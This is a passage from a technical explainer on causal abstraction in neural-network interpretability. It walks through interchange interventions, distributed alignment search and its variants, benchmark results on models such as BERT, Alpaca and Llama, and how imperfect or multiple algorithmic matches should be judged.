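The network fails the test in two kinds of cases. In 48 base-source pairs, the source's first pair is (0, 1) and the base's is not. Only $h_2$ registers that the source's objects differ, so the swap copies a 0 from $h_1$, as it would from a matching pair. The network then computes its output as if the first pair matched, while the circuit has $B_1 = 0$. In the other 32 base-source pairs, the base's first pair is (0, 1) and the source's first pair matches. The swap replaces a 0 in $h_1$ with another 0, and $h_2$ still registers the difference between the base's objects. The network then computes its output as if the first pair differed, while the circuit has $B_1 = 1$.

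A score of 68.75% is less impressive than it sounds, because even a poor choice of units can score 50%. If we assigned $B_1$ to a unit with no effect, the network would keep its answer for the base input. That answer is right whenever the two inputs agree on $B_1$, so the score would be 50%. If we instead assigned $B_1$ to all four hidden units, every swap would give the normal answer for the source input. That answer is right only when the two inputs agree on $B_2$, so the score would again be 50%.

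The score also depends on which inputs the researcher tries. All 80 failures involve an input whose first pair is (0, 1). Without those four inputs, 12 inputs and 144 pairs would remain, and the wrong assignment would pass on every pair. It would actually be correct for those 12 inputs, because $h_2$ is always 0 and $h_1$ alone detects a difference.

### Which states does the test cover?

Because the values are borrowed, the researcher doesn't have to write out most of the abstraction map, only which group of units goes with which variable and how the two models' inputs and outputs correspond. Geiger and colleagues construct the rest by running both models on the same inputs. The activations that a group of units has for an input translate to the value that the matching variable in the algorithm has for that input. In the tiny network, this rule translates $(h_1, h_2) = (0, 0)$ to $B_1 =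 1$, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to $B_1 = 0$.

The rule doesn't translate activations that no input produces. It therefore gives us no value for $B_2$ when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both 7, so the earlier question of whether the models must agree in that case doesn't arise. An abstraction is input-restricted if researchers test it only with values that some actual input, or an earlier swap, produces. This limits the test to values that the network uses, but even a perfect score then doesn't show how the network would treat other values.

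If two inputs produce the same activations but give the algorithm's variable different values, no translation is consistent and the abstraction fails. The wrong assignment has this defect, because $h_1$ is 0 both for (0, 0), whose entries match, and for (0, 1), whose entries don't.

The restriction applies only to the borrowed values, so a swap can still create a hidden state that no input produces. Copying only $h_1$ from a source that begins (1, 0) into a base that begins (0, 1) makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both 1, which never happens in a normal run. In 8 of these 16 source-base pairs, the last two objects in the base differ, and the network passes only because of its −0.99 weights. Replacing those weights with 0 would not change the network's answer on any of the 16 inputs, but it would make those 8 pairs fail and lower the score of the wrong assignment to 168 out of 256. So two networks that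 give the same answer on every input can get different scores under the same assignment.

A swap can also borrow a value from a run that already contains a swap. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention. For example, suppose a network adds four digits, and the algorithm keeps a running total after two digits and another after three:

- Run the network on (4, 5, 6, 7) and record the activations for the total after two digits, which is 9.
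- Run it on (2, 0, 5, 1) with those activations in place. The total after three digits should now be 9 + 5 = 14. Record the activations for this total.
- Run it on (1, 2, 3, 4) with these new activations in place. The output should be 14 + 4 = 18, where it would normally be 10.

An ordinary swap of the total after two digits lets the change reach the output by any route. The recursive swap passes on only what reached the activations for the total after three digits, so it checks whether the network's steps connect as the algorithm's do. It can also test activations that no single input produces. Any network that has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction must also pass all these recursive swaps.

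Interpretability researchers also use interchange interventions under other names. "Activation patching" usually means an interchange intervention, as in Huang and Chang's experiments on counting, although some researchers use the term more broadly. Many patch activations just to see which parts of a network matter, without an algorithm that predicts the new output. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes activations only from source inputs that give the algorithm's variable the same value as the base input does. It also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

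### The first large test

The 2021 paper was the first to apply the full method to a difficult language task. According to the Stanford AI Lab, Geiger had used an early version in 2020 to study how transformers handle negation and relations between word meanings. In the 2021 version, researchers write down an algorithm, search the network for places that might hold its variables, and test each candidate with interchange interventions.

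Geiger and colleagues use another network that adds three digits to illustrate the weakness of probing. Its hidden units are $u_1 = x + y$, $u_2 = x + y + z$ and $u_3 = z$, and its output is $u_2$. A probe can read $x + y$ from $u_1$ perfectly, but swapping $u_1$ never changes the output. If we assign $T$ to $u_1$, a swap passes only when the two inputs have the same $x + y$, which gives an IIA of 6.7%.

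Swaps can also show that a much sparser algorithm is an abstraction of a densely connected network. In a fully connected network, the activations that hold $x + y$ may also vary with $z$. If the network still outputs the source's $x + y$ plus the base's $z$ after every swap, that variation doesn't affect the answer, and the algorithm can omit any link from $z$ to $T$.

The language task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset, MQNLI, consists of sentences built from templates with several quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread", while "every silly professor sells not every book" neither entails nor contradicts "every silly professor sells not every chair".

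The dataset's makers had labelled the sentence pairs with an algorithm, which gave Geiger and colleagues a ready-made high-level model. The algorithm lines up the two sentences phrase by phrase and works up a tree, comparing first single words, such as the two objects' nouns or their adjectives, then larger phrases, and finally the whole sentences. Each inner variable holds the relation between two matching phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea", or two phrases that include a negation.

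Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on the hardest version of the task, which has the smallest training set that would let a simple symbolic model solve the test set perfectly. One was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word, and it started from random weights. The other was BERT, a transformer that Google had already trained on ordinary text. Both scored above 99% on the training examples. On the test set, BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%. BERT also beat a network that earlier researchers had built around the task's tree structure, which scored 80.2%. Without its earlier training on ordinary text, BERT scored only about 49%.

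A natural explanation was that BERT had learned something like the tree, but test scores alone could not confirm this. Geiger and colleagues wrote several simplified versions of the labelling algorithm and ran interchange interventions at many places in each network where the algorithm's inner variables might be located. They found parts of the tree's causal structure in BERT and none in the LSTM. For those parts, when a swap replaced one phrase relation with another, BERT's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. This showed that BERT used the information about how two phrases were related, whereas a probe might have detected only that the information was present.

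The result for BERT is more informative than the contrast with the LSTM, because the LSTM got more than half of the test examples wrong and so could not have matched an algorithm that gets them all right, whatever its internal structure. Geiger and colleagues trained both networks to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases as well as between whole sentences. This helped BERT by training it directly to compute the values of the variables they later looked for, though nothing in the training required it to use those values when it judged a whole sentence. Because the search assigned each variable to its own set of neurons, it could have missed any part of the tree that shows up only in rotated coordinates.

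## How is a concept found when it is spread over many neurons?

Any search that assigns each concept to its own set of neurons can miss concepts in the same way as the 2021 search of BERT. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons for abandoning such searches. First, there are too many assignments to try. A layer of BERT has 768 neurons, and if each can belong to the first of two variables, to the second or to neither, there are more than $10^{366}$ possible assignments. Second, there is no particular reason for a network to reserve neurons for concepts. A later layer can read a weighted sum of many neurons as easily as one, so a single neuron may contribute to several concepts. Cognitive scientists proposed this in the 1980s and called it distributed representation.

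Their smallest example is a variant of the rotated model described earlier, which should answer 1 only when both its binary inputs are 1. Its two hidden units turn the inputs the other way:

$$h_1 = 0.940\,x_1 - 0.342\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2.$$

The network outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four input combinations. The algorithm has one inner variable for each input, $V_1 = x_1$ and $V_2 = x_2$, and outputs 1 when both are 1.

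Suppose we match $V_1$ to $h_1$, and take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, $V_1$ becomes 1 and $V_2$ is already 1, so the output is 1. In the network, the swap raises $h_1$ from −0.342 to 0.598 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.940. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs 0. The outputs differ because $h_2$ also depends on the first input, and the swap did not update it. The other 15 base-source pairs pass, so the IIA is 93.75%, but the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the network under this assignment.

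Now measure the same hidden state along axes turned by 20 degrees:

$$z_1 = 0.940\,h_1 + 0.342\,h_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.342\,h_1 + 0.940\,h_2.$$

Substituting the formulas for $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$. If we match $V_1$ to $z_1$ instead, all 16 pairs pass.

### Learning the rotation

In this example we could work out the angle from the weights. That is hopeless in a trained network with hundreds of dimensions, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples. The researcher first picks a layer and the number of coordinates, $k$, that the variable will get. DAS then repeats these steps:

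1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by $R$, an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (or reflects) vectors without changing their lengths.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network from there.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compute a loss, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer.
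6. Adjust $R$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The network's own weights never change.

For a single variable, let $Q$ be the first $k$ rows of $R$. The new hidden state is then

$$h' = h_b + Q^{\top}(Q h_s - Q h_b).$$

With several variables, each has its own block of coordinates and may have its own source input $s_j$:

$$h' = R^{-1}\Big(P_0 R h_b + \sum_j P_j R h_{s_j}\Big).$$

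Here $P_j$ keeps the coordinates of variable $j$ and sets the rest to zero, and $P_0$ keeps the coordinates that belong to no variable.

In the two-unit network, with $k = 1$, the only thing to learn is an angle $\theta$, and $Q = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. We can follow the pair that failed, with $h_b = (-0.342, 0.940)$ and $h_s = (0.598, 1.282)$. At 0 degrees the swap copies $h_1$ alone and the sum is 1.54, as before. At 10 degrees the sum is 1.74, which is closer to 1.8 but still gives the wrong answer. At 20 degrees, $Qh_s = 1$ and $Qh_b = 0$, so

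$$h' = (-0.342,\; 0.940) + 1 \times (0.940,\; 0.342) = (0.598,\; 1.282),$$

and the sum is 1.88. The network now answers 1, as the algorithm predicts. Between 0 and 10 degrees the IIA did not move at all, even though the angle was improving. This is why DAS trains on a loss that varies smoothly with the network's output probabilities and uses IIA only to report the result.

This pair alone would push the angle well past 20 degrees, but other pairs keep it smaller. With base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), the answer should be 1, and at 30 degrees the sum falls to 1.64. All 16 pairs pass at any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees, so even a perfect IIA locates the direction only roughly.

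### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on the matching task, this time with a trained network. Each object was a random vector of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. The network answered perfectly, even on vectors it had not seen in training. They then searched each layer for the inner variables of three algorithms that solve the task. The table gives the IIA when each variable had eight coordinates. For comparison, it also includes two searches restricted to neurons.

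| Inner variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair match | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair match | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Whether each pair match, best window of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Whether each pair match, neurons nearest to the learned axes | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

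Chance is about 0.50. In the first layer, the network matches the algorithm that psychologists had proposed, and the match depends on the rotation. Scores fall to near chance in later layers, presumably because the network has by then combined the two relations into an answer. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the pairs that DAS trained on. The two blocks of eight coordinates fill the 16-unit layer, but smaller blocks did nearly as well, scoring 0.97 with two coordinates per variable and 0.88 with one.

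DAS scored no better than 0.90 on the first relation alone (the second row of the table). This is odd, because a rotation that handles both relations perfectly should also handle the first by itself, using the same eight coordinates. Gradient descent can evidently miss a subspace that exists, so a mediocre score may reflect the search rather than the network. The neuron searches were limited too. The one that produced 0.60 tried only windows of adjacent neurons and missed the assignment that scored 0.73.

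A follow-up test checked whether the subspace for "the first pair match" only stored the objects' identities. It used a second rotation, confined to that subspace, to look for the first object's identity and scored 0.51. The network had computed the relation and no longer kept the objects' identities there.

The same test came out differently for a version of BERT trained to judge entailment between sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match in layer 9 for an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentence contains a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. The nearest assignment of neurons scored 0.51. But the second rotation split the entailment subspace into representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the pair of words side by side, and a swap that moves both words also moves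 the relation between them. (The paper prints the same nine scores for the windows of neurons in both experiments, so one set is probably a copying error.)

### Larger models and less searching by hand

DAS still left the researcher to choose $k$. For a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions, that could mean up to 1,024 separate searches at each location. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. It gives variable $j$ the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, and weights coordinate $i$ by

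$$M_j(i) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. During training, each coordinate is a blend of the source's value and the base's value in proportion to this weight, so gradient descent can move the boundaries. The number $\beta$ shrinks as training proceeds, which sharpens the edges, and for the final evaluation every weight is rounded to 0 or 1.

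They tested it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. Four algorithms could solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not tell them apart:

| Inner variable or variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation, roughly |
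|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself, as one value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check boundaries did far better than the others. An IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy, as in the first row, because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions. The subspaces also worked on inputs unlike those used to find them. A rotation learned for prices between \$5.49 and \$8.49 scored 0.95 on a range of \$2.51 to \$5.51, and scores held at 0.83 when Wu and colleagues added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In an untrained model of the same design, Boundless DAS scored up to 69%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer, and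 its score fell to 0% on the same robustness checks.

All four candidate algorithms were correct, however, so the experiment could not reveal whether Alpaca was using a rule of thumb. A more recent study found evidence that models use such rules for a harder comparison. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, then tried to predict the models' preferences from simple formulas. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that were close, the true difference in length explained 2% of the variation in its preference. A formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76%.

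The location also still had to be searched for by hand, since nobody knows in advance which token's hidden state carries a concept such as the country of a city. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the location. It takes a description in words, such as "the country of a city", and reads the hidden states of the model under study for both prompts. If the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the source prompt is "I love Paris", it might pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris". It also adjusts the subspace to suit the description by reflecting a learned set of axes, which keeps them at right angles. Replacing the values in that subspace at "Vienna" with those from "Paris" should then make the model complete the base prompt with "France".

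HyperDAS set a new record with Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing the others. It still searches one layer at a time. Its second network reads so much that it could insert the right answer into the model instead of finding it there. Sun and colleagues discuss this risk, and restricted the intervention to a swap in a linear subspace partly to reduce it.

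### How well does it work now?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares DAS with its main alternatives on the same tasks and swaps. Each alternative learns which of a fixed set of features to swap. The features may be neurons or the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break hidden states into many directions without concept labels. The crudest baseline swaps the whole hidden state. The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

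| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, simple multiple-choice questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right option, school science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
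| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS scores highest in every row, as expected, because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to build its features. Neurons do surprisingly well. In the original experiment, the best assignment of neurons scored 0.73 and DAS scored 1.00, but here the best layer for science questions gives 82% with neurons and 84% with DAS. In these models, a well-chosen set of neurons captures a good part of what a rotation captures. The autoencoder features, which many researchers had hoped would be better units than neurons, were generally worse.

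The clearest failure was on the carry variable. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B model, DAS reached only 35% in its best layer, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may encode it non-linearly.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same Llama model, makes the first explanation more plausible. It tested the model on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. The study used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month in the hidden state for the prompt's last token. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, swaps of either input succeeded more than 95% of the time on the calendar and clock tasks. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points,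 while swaps of the result began to work and reached 100%. The search therefore located the step that combines the inputs, as well as the variables themselves. The subspaces for months and weekdays had only eight dimensions, out of 4,096.

It also led to a prediction that the questions alone would not suggest. If the model counted round a twelve-month cycle, this step should produce a month. Feucht and colleagues suspected that it produced an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers turn into February. When they copied the relevant subspaces from a month question into an addition prompt, the model answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never with a month. Copying even worked for some questions that the model had got wrong. For "twenty months after October", the subspaces often contained the sum, 30, so the mistake must have come later, in converting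 30 to a month.

The model represents these sums as angles. For a period of 10, each number is a point on a circle, and adding 1 moves the point a tenth of the way round, so 4 and 14 share a position. They fall at different positions on circles with other periods, such as 20 and 50. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, in groups that each handle one period. A model that adds this way may not need a separate variable for the carry.

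Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had less success finding carries in Olmo-3-7B, a model that writes out its working. Probes could read the carries from its hidden states. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to try to switch a carry between 0 and 1, on problems where this should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs of problems, the model gave the full predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) at a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning, and for eight pairs (12.5%) in its final version. Copying whole hidden states over a stretch of eight tokens never produced it. These scores are not directly comparable with the benchmark's, because every swap here should change the answer, while some of the benchmark's should leave it unchanged. Dalton lists several possible causes that the experiment cannot separate: a non-linear or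 widely distributed code, the wrong location, poor optimisation, or a model that does not use carries as the textbook method does.

In some cases between these extremes, several hypotheses each get partial support. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose pronouns. For example, a text calls a technician "they", then calls a customer "she", and then refers to the technician again. A model might retrieve the technician's pronoun (memory), repeat the most recent one (recency), or use the stereotypical "he". Boundless DAS found a subspace for each mechanism in all six models searched this way. The best scores for memory, recency and stereotype were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 in Gemma-2-9B, and 0.94, 0.64 and 0.67 in OLMo-2-7B. These scores are inflated because two mechanisms predict the same pronoun on some of the inputs.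 On data built to separate the mechanisms, the recency subspace stayed distinct, but the memory and stereotype subspaces behaved much alike.

### Do networks encode concepts linearly?

All these searches assume that each variable occupies a linear subspace and that the subspaces of different variables are at right angles, as Laird (2024) explains in *Distributed Alignment Search*, an introduction to the method. Laird derives the second assumption from the variables being independent, but independence doesn't imply right angles. A network could store one quantity along the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated one along (0.6, 0.8). No rotation would then give each quantity its own axis, though a linear map that also stretches the space could. DAS might therefore have trouble with concepts even when they are linear.

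The successes above are evidence that the assumption often holds well enough. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, add evidence from an intervention limited to one dimension. In four language models, they used DAS to learn a single direction for a grammatical contrast in one language, such as singular against plural subjects, and then swapped activations along that direction in sentences from other languages. This shifted the odds towards the right verb significantly more than in control tests with unrelated words or other constructions, and the effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Binary contrasts are an easier test of linear encoding than variables with many values, though, because two values can always be two points on a line.

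Months are such a variable, and language models arrange them in a circle, as Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 and Feucht and colleagues confirmed. Numbers have a related structure, a helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark described the same year. It combines circular coordinates with one that rises steadily. Both shapes contradict the idea that every concept is a single direction, but DAS can still handle them. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, and DAS can swap both of the plane's coordinates together. The month circle also shows that a model may not use a structure that is visible in it. At the final token, the circle was missing from layer 18, where the model did its adding, and reappeared only several layers later.

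"Onion" representations are a counterexample. Csordás and colleagues described them in 2024 in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. The networks were trained to repeat a sequence they had just read, and they marked each token's position by the size of its vector instead of its direction, with a different scale for each position. Decimal notation similarly puts the 2 and the 7 of 27 on a single axis, at scales of ten and one, so no rotation can give the tens digit its own coordinate. DAS would fail on such a code however long it trained, even though the network uses the information.

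It is harder to say whether pretrained language models have causal variables like this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the best candidate among these results, which comes from a competition based on the same benchmark. One team added non-linear steps to DAS, and the best score for a city's country in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 64% to 79%. On the carry, where a non-linear code had seemed a likely explanation, the one variant tested did no better than ordinary DAS.

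The gain on countries is not yet evidence of a non-linear variable. The more elaborate of the team's two methods used its extra network only during training, so the network may just have helped the search find a better linear subspace. This method also scored about the same as the simpler one, which added a single non-linear function. And a flexible enough non-linear map can produce a match regardless of what the model computes, which is why Arad and colleagues call for more controls. Convincing evidence would require a variable that linear searches fail to change, a non-linear map that changes it on new inputs, and a check that the same kind of map fails on a network known to lack the variable.

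## What follows when the match is imperfect or several algorithms match?

Few of the searches described so far ended in a perfect score. Under the exact definitions of abstraction, an algorithm with any lower score is not an abstraction of the network. That standard is too strict for most of science. Engineers routinely use the ideal gas law, for example, though it is slightly wrong for every real gas. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore extended the theory to measure how wrong a high-level model is.

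### Measuring the error

The approximate version computes the high-level state by both routes, intervening then translating and translating then intervening, and measures the distance between the two results. For a low-level intervention $i$ in a context $u$, the error is

$$e(i, u) = d\big(\tau(L_i(u)),\; H_{\omega(i)}(u')\big),$$

where $u'$ is the high-level counterpart of $u$. The researcher has to choose the distance $d$, and the choice depends on what they care about. Someone who has no interest in one of the variables can give it no weight, and errors in that variable then cost nothing. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance $\alpha$ if the error never exceeds $\alpha$, whatever the context and whichever allowed intervention we make.

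That is a worst-case standard, and it can differ a lot from an average. In the election where the chair has a double vote, the proposal needs three of the four votes, but the faulty high-level model passes it whenever at least two people vote yes. Suppose the distance is 0 if the two states agree and 1 if they don't, and the only interventions considered are those that fix all three people's votes. The models disagree on one of these eight interventions: when only the chair votes no, the proposal fails but the high-level model passes it. The worst-case error is therefore 1, the largest possible, while the average error is 1/8.

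Beckers and colleagues also define a measure between these two. For each high-level intervention, it averages the error over the low-level interventions that could carry it out, then takes the largest of these averages. Three low-level interventions set the number of yes votes to 2, and one of them gives the wrong outcome, so the error is 1/3 if the three are equally likely. This measure suits cases where people control only the high-level variable. Someone who sets a room to 70°F could in principle get one very hot corner and ice everywhere else, but a heater with a fan will almost never produce that, so it should get almost no weight in the average.

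An average also doesn't show how large individual errors are. A model that is always off by 0.1 degrees has the same average error as one that is exact 99% of the time and off by 10 degrees the other 1%. For users who care only about large errors, Beckers and colleagues measure the probability that the error reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one degree, that probability is 0 for the first model and 1% for the second.

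IIA is an average too, so a good score does not rule out a bad worst case.

### What a score of 90% can hide

Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the inputs belong to a rare class, and that a swap fails whenever the base or the source comes from that class. All other swaps succeed. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = (1 - r)^2.$$

If the rare class makes up 5% of the inputs, the IIA is 90.25%, even though the supposed concept fails whenever the class is involved. At 1%, the IIA is 98%. In ARC's example of the guarded diamond, the scenarios the owners care about are those with a tampered camera, and these might well be that rare.

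A bad variable will rarely fail every swap, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If half the swaps that involve the rare class pass by luck, the class can be twice as large with about the same IIA. When the class makes up 10% of the inputs, the IIA is $0.81 + 0.19 \times 0.5 = 90.5\%$.

Lucky passes are also the reason to compare IIA with the score of doing nothing. If the network normally answers correctly, a part with no effect on the output scores $q$, the share of swaps that should not change the answer. In the matching task $q$ was 50%. On a task where it is 80%, a score of 90% may mean that only half the swaps that should have changed the answer did so. A fairer figure is the share of the possible improvement that the variable achieves:

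$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - q}{1 - q}.$$

In the Alpaca experiment on price ranges, the variable for the lower bound achieved 80% of the possible improvement over the random-rotation baseline, while the variable for the whole range achieved only 30%.

The score also depends on which swaps the researcher samples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, took a network that recognizes handwritten digits, merged the 512 units of one layer into 256, and treated the smaller network as the high-level model. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The abstraction was the same in both cases, so a score means little unless the researcher says which inputs and interventions it averages over.

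Asiaee also asks for confidence intervals, which papers in this field often omit. By a standard bound, estimating IIA to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 swaps. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance, but many researchers watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks settled. Asiaee's intervals stay valid under repeated checking. A simple version needed 1,219 swaps to establish that the 98.4% abstraction was above 90%, and a version that uses low variance needed 93. Confidence intervals don't solve the problem of the rare class, because an accurate score of 98% can still hide it.

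To find such failures, researchers have to look at which swaps fail. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, which was trained to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where each of the three statements is true half the time. They searched the model for the final answer and found a location with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups, according to whether "P and Q" was true. Swaps nearly always succeeded within either group but often failed between them.

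This is what we would expect if the location held only R. A swap would then pass whenever R is true in the source. When R is false, it would pass only if the two inputs agree on "P and Q", which happens 5/8 of the time. The expected score is therefore $1/2 + 1/2 \times 5/8$, or 81%, close to what Li and colleagues observed, while doing nothing would score 53%. A separate search did find R at that location. So one variable scored fairly well because the location held a different variable that often has the same value, and the pattern of failures showed what the algorithm was missing.

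Li and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, retrieves an answer from a list by its position. Each prompt lists ten people and what each of them poured, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks about one of them. Swaps supported the hypothesis for the first three positions and the last, but much less well for those in the middle, as an earlier study had also found. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal features which new prompts the hypothesis would explain well. Among the prompts it selected, IIA was 98%.

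In another example, they used a variant of DAS to look for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. The IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. However, swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score well on these pairs. The high scores within each language are therefore no evidence that the subspace encodes language.

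### Different algorithms for different inputs

When an algorithm fits only some inputs, the network may be processing the rest differently. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to trace the sum through its twelve layers. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, every partial sum got an intermediate score, with "first plus second" scoring higher than the other two. They concluded that at a given layer the computation is further along for some inputs than for others, so no single algorithm can describe that layer.

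Pîslar and colleagues use a combined model, which assigns each input to one of several algorithms. For each candidate algorithm, a program looks for the largest set of inputs on which swaps reach a required IIA. It assigns the largest of these sets to the corresponding algorithm, removes those inputs and repeats the search. Any inputs left over go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step. This algorithm always passes, because swapping the whole answer gives the source's answer, but it explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the IIA and the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers.

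They also trained GPT-2 on 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". When they required an IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half the expressions. One combination, which used the value of X both before and after the "not" in front of it, covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, each algorithm covered every input by itself, so combining them gained nothing.

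However, the program counts only swaps between inputs in the same set, and the sets need not follow any rule that a person could state. A list of which of 64 expressions go with which algorithm is a weak explanation of how a network does logic. The classifier that Li and colleagues train is a partial safeguard against arbitrary sets, since it can succeed on new inputs only if there is some regularity to learn.

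An algorithm that fits a network better does not always explain it better. A network might solve the matching task except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. We could write that exception into the algorithm and score 100%. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, partly because simple algorithms are likely to predict better. The simpler algorithm also lets us say that the network *misrepresents* the mismatched pair, which we couldn't say if the algorithm included the exception, because the network would then never make a mistake.

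### Several perfect matches

Several algorithms may each score perfectly on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Each network had two inputs and two small hidden layers, and learned a logic gate such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be written as 56 different formulas of the depth that such a network could carry out. For each formula, they tried every way of assigning its inner variables to groups of units, and kept the assignments that had 100% IIA on every variable.

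One XOR network with three units per hidden layer had 159 perfect placements across just two tested formulas, with some for each. Over many networks, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 with two units per layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. These searches used the original units without rotation, so the large number of matches did not depend on powerful maps, which make matches even easier to find.

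(They also ran a second search, which starts by finding parts of the network that compute the gate alone and then labels their units. In the same XOR network it produced 85 parts with an average of 536 labellings each. That search checks consistency without swapping anything, so its much larger numbers say less about causal abstraction.)

Some of the variety is superficial. In another XOR network, 4 of the 56 formulas passed. Two of them were

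$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \quad \text{and} \quad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big).$$

The inner variables of the second formula are the negations of those of the first and are placed on the same units, so the formulas differ only in whether we say that a unit stands for "A or B" or for "neither". The other two formulas are related to each other in the same way, and each adds a redundant step to the first two, so there are only two distinct algorithms. But relabelling does not explain why "A or B" could go on either the first or the third unit of this network's first layer.

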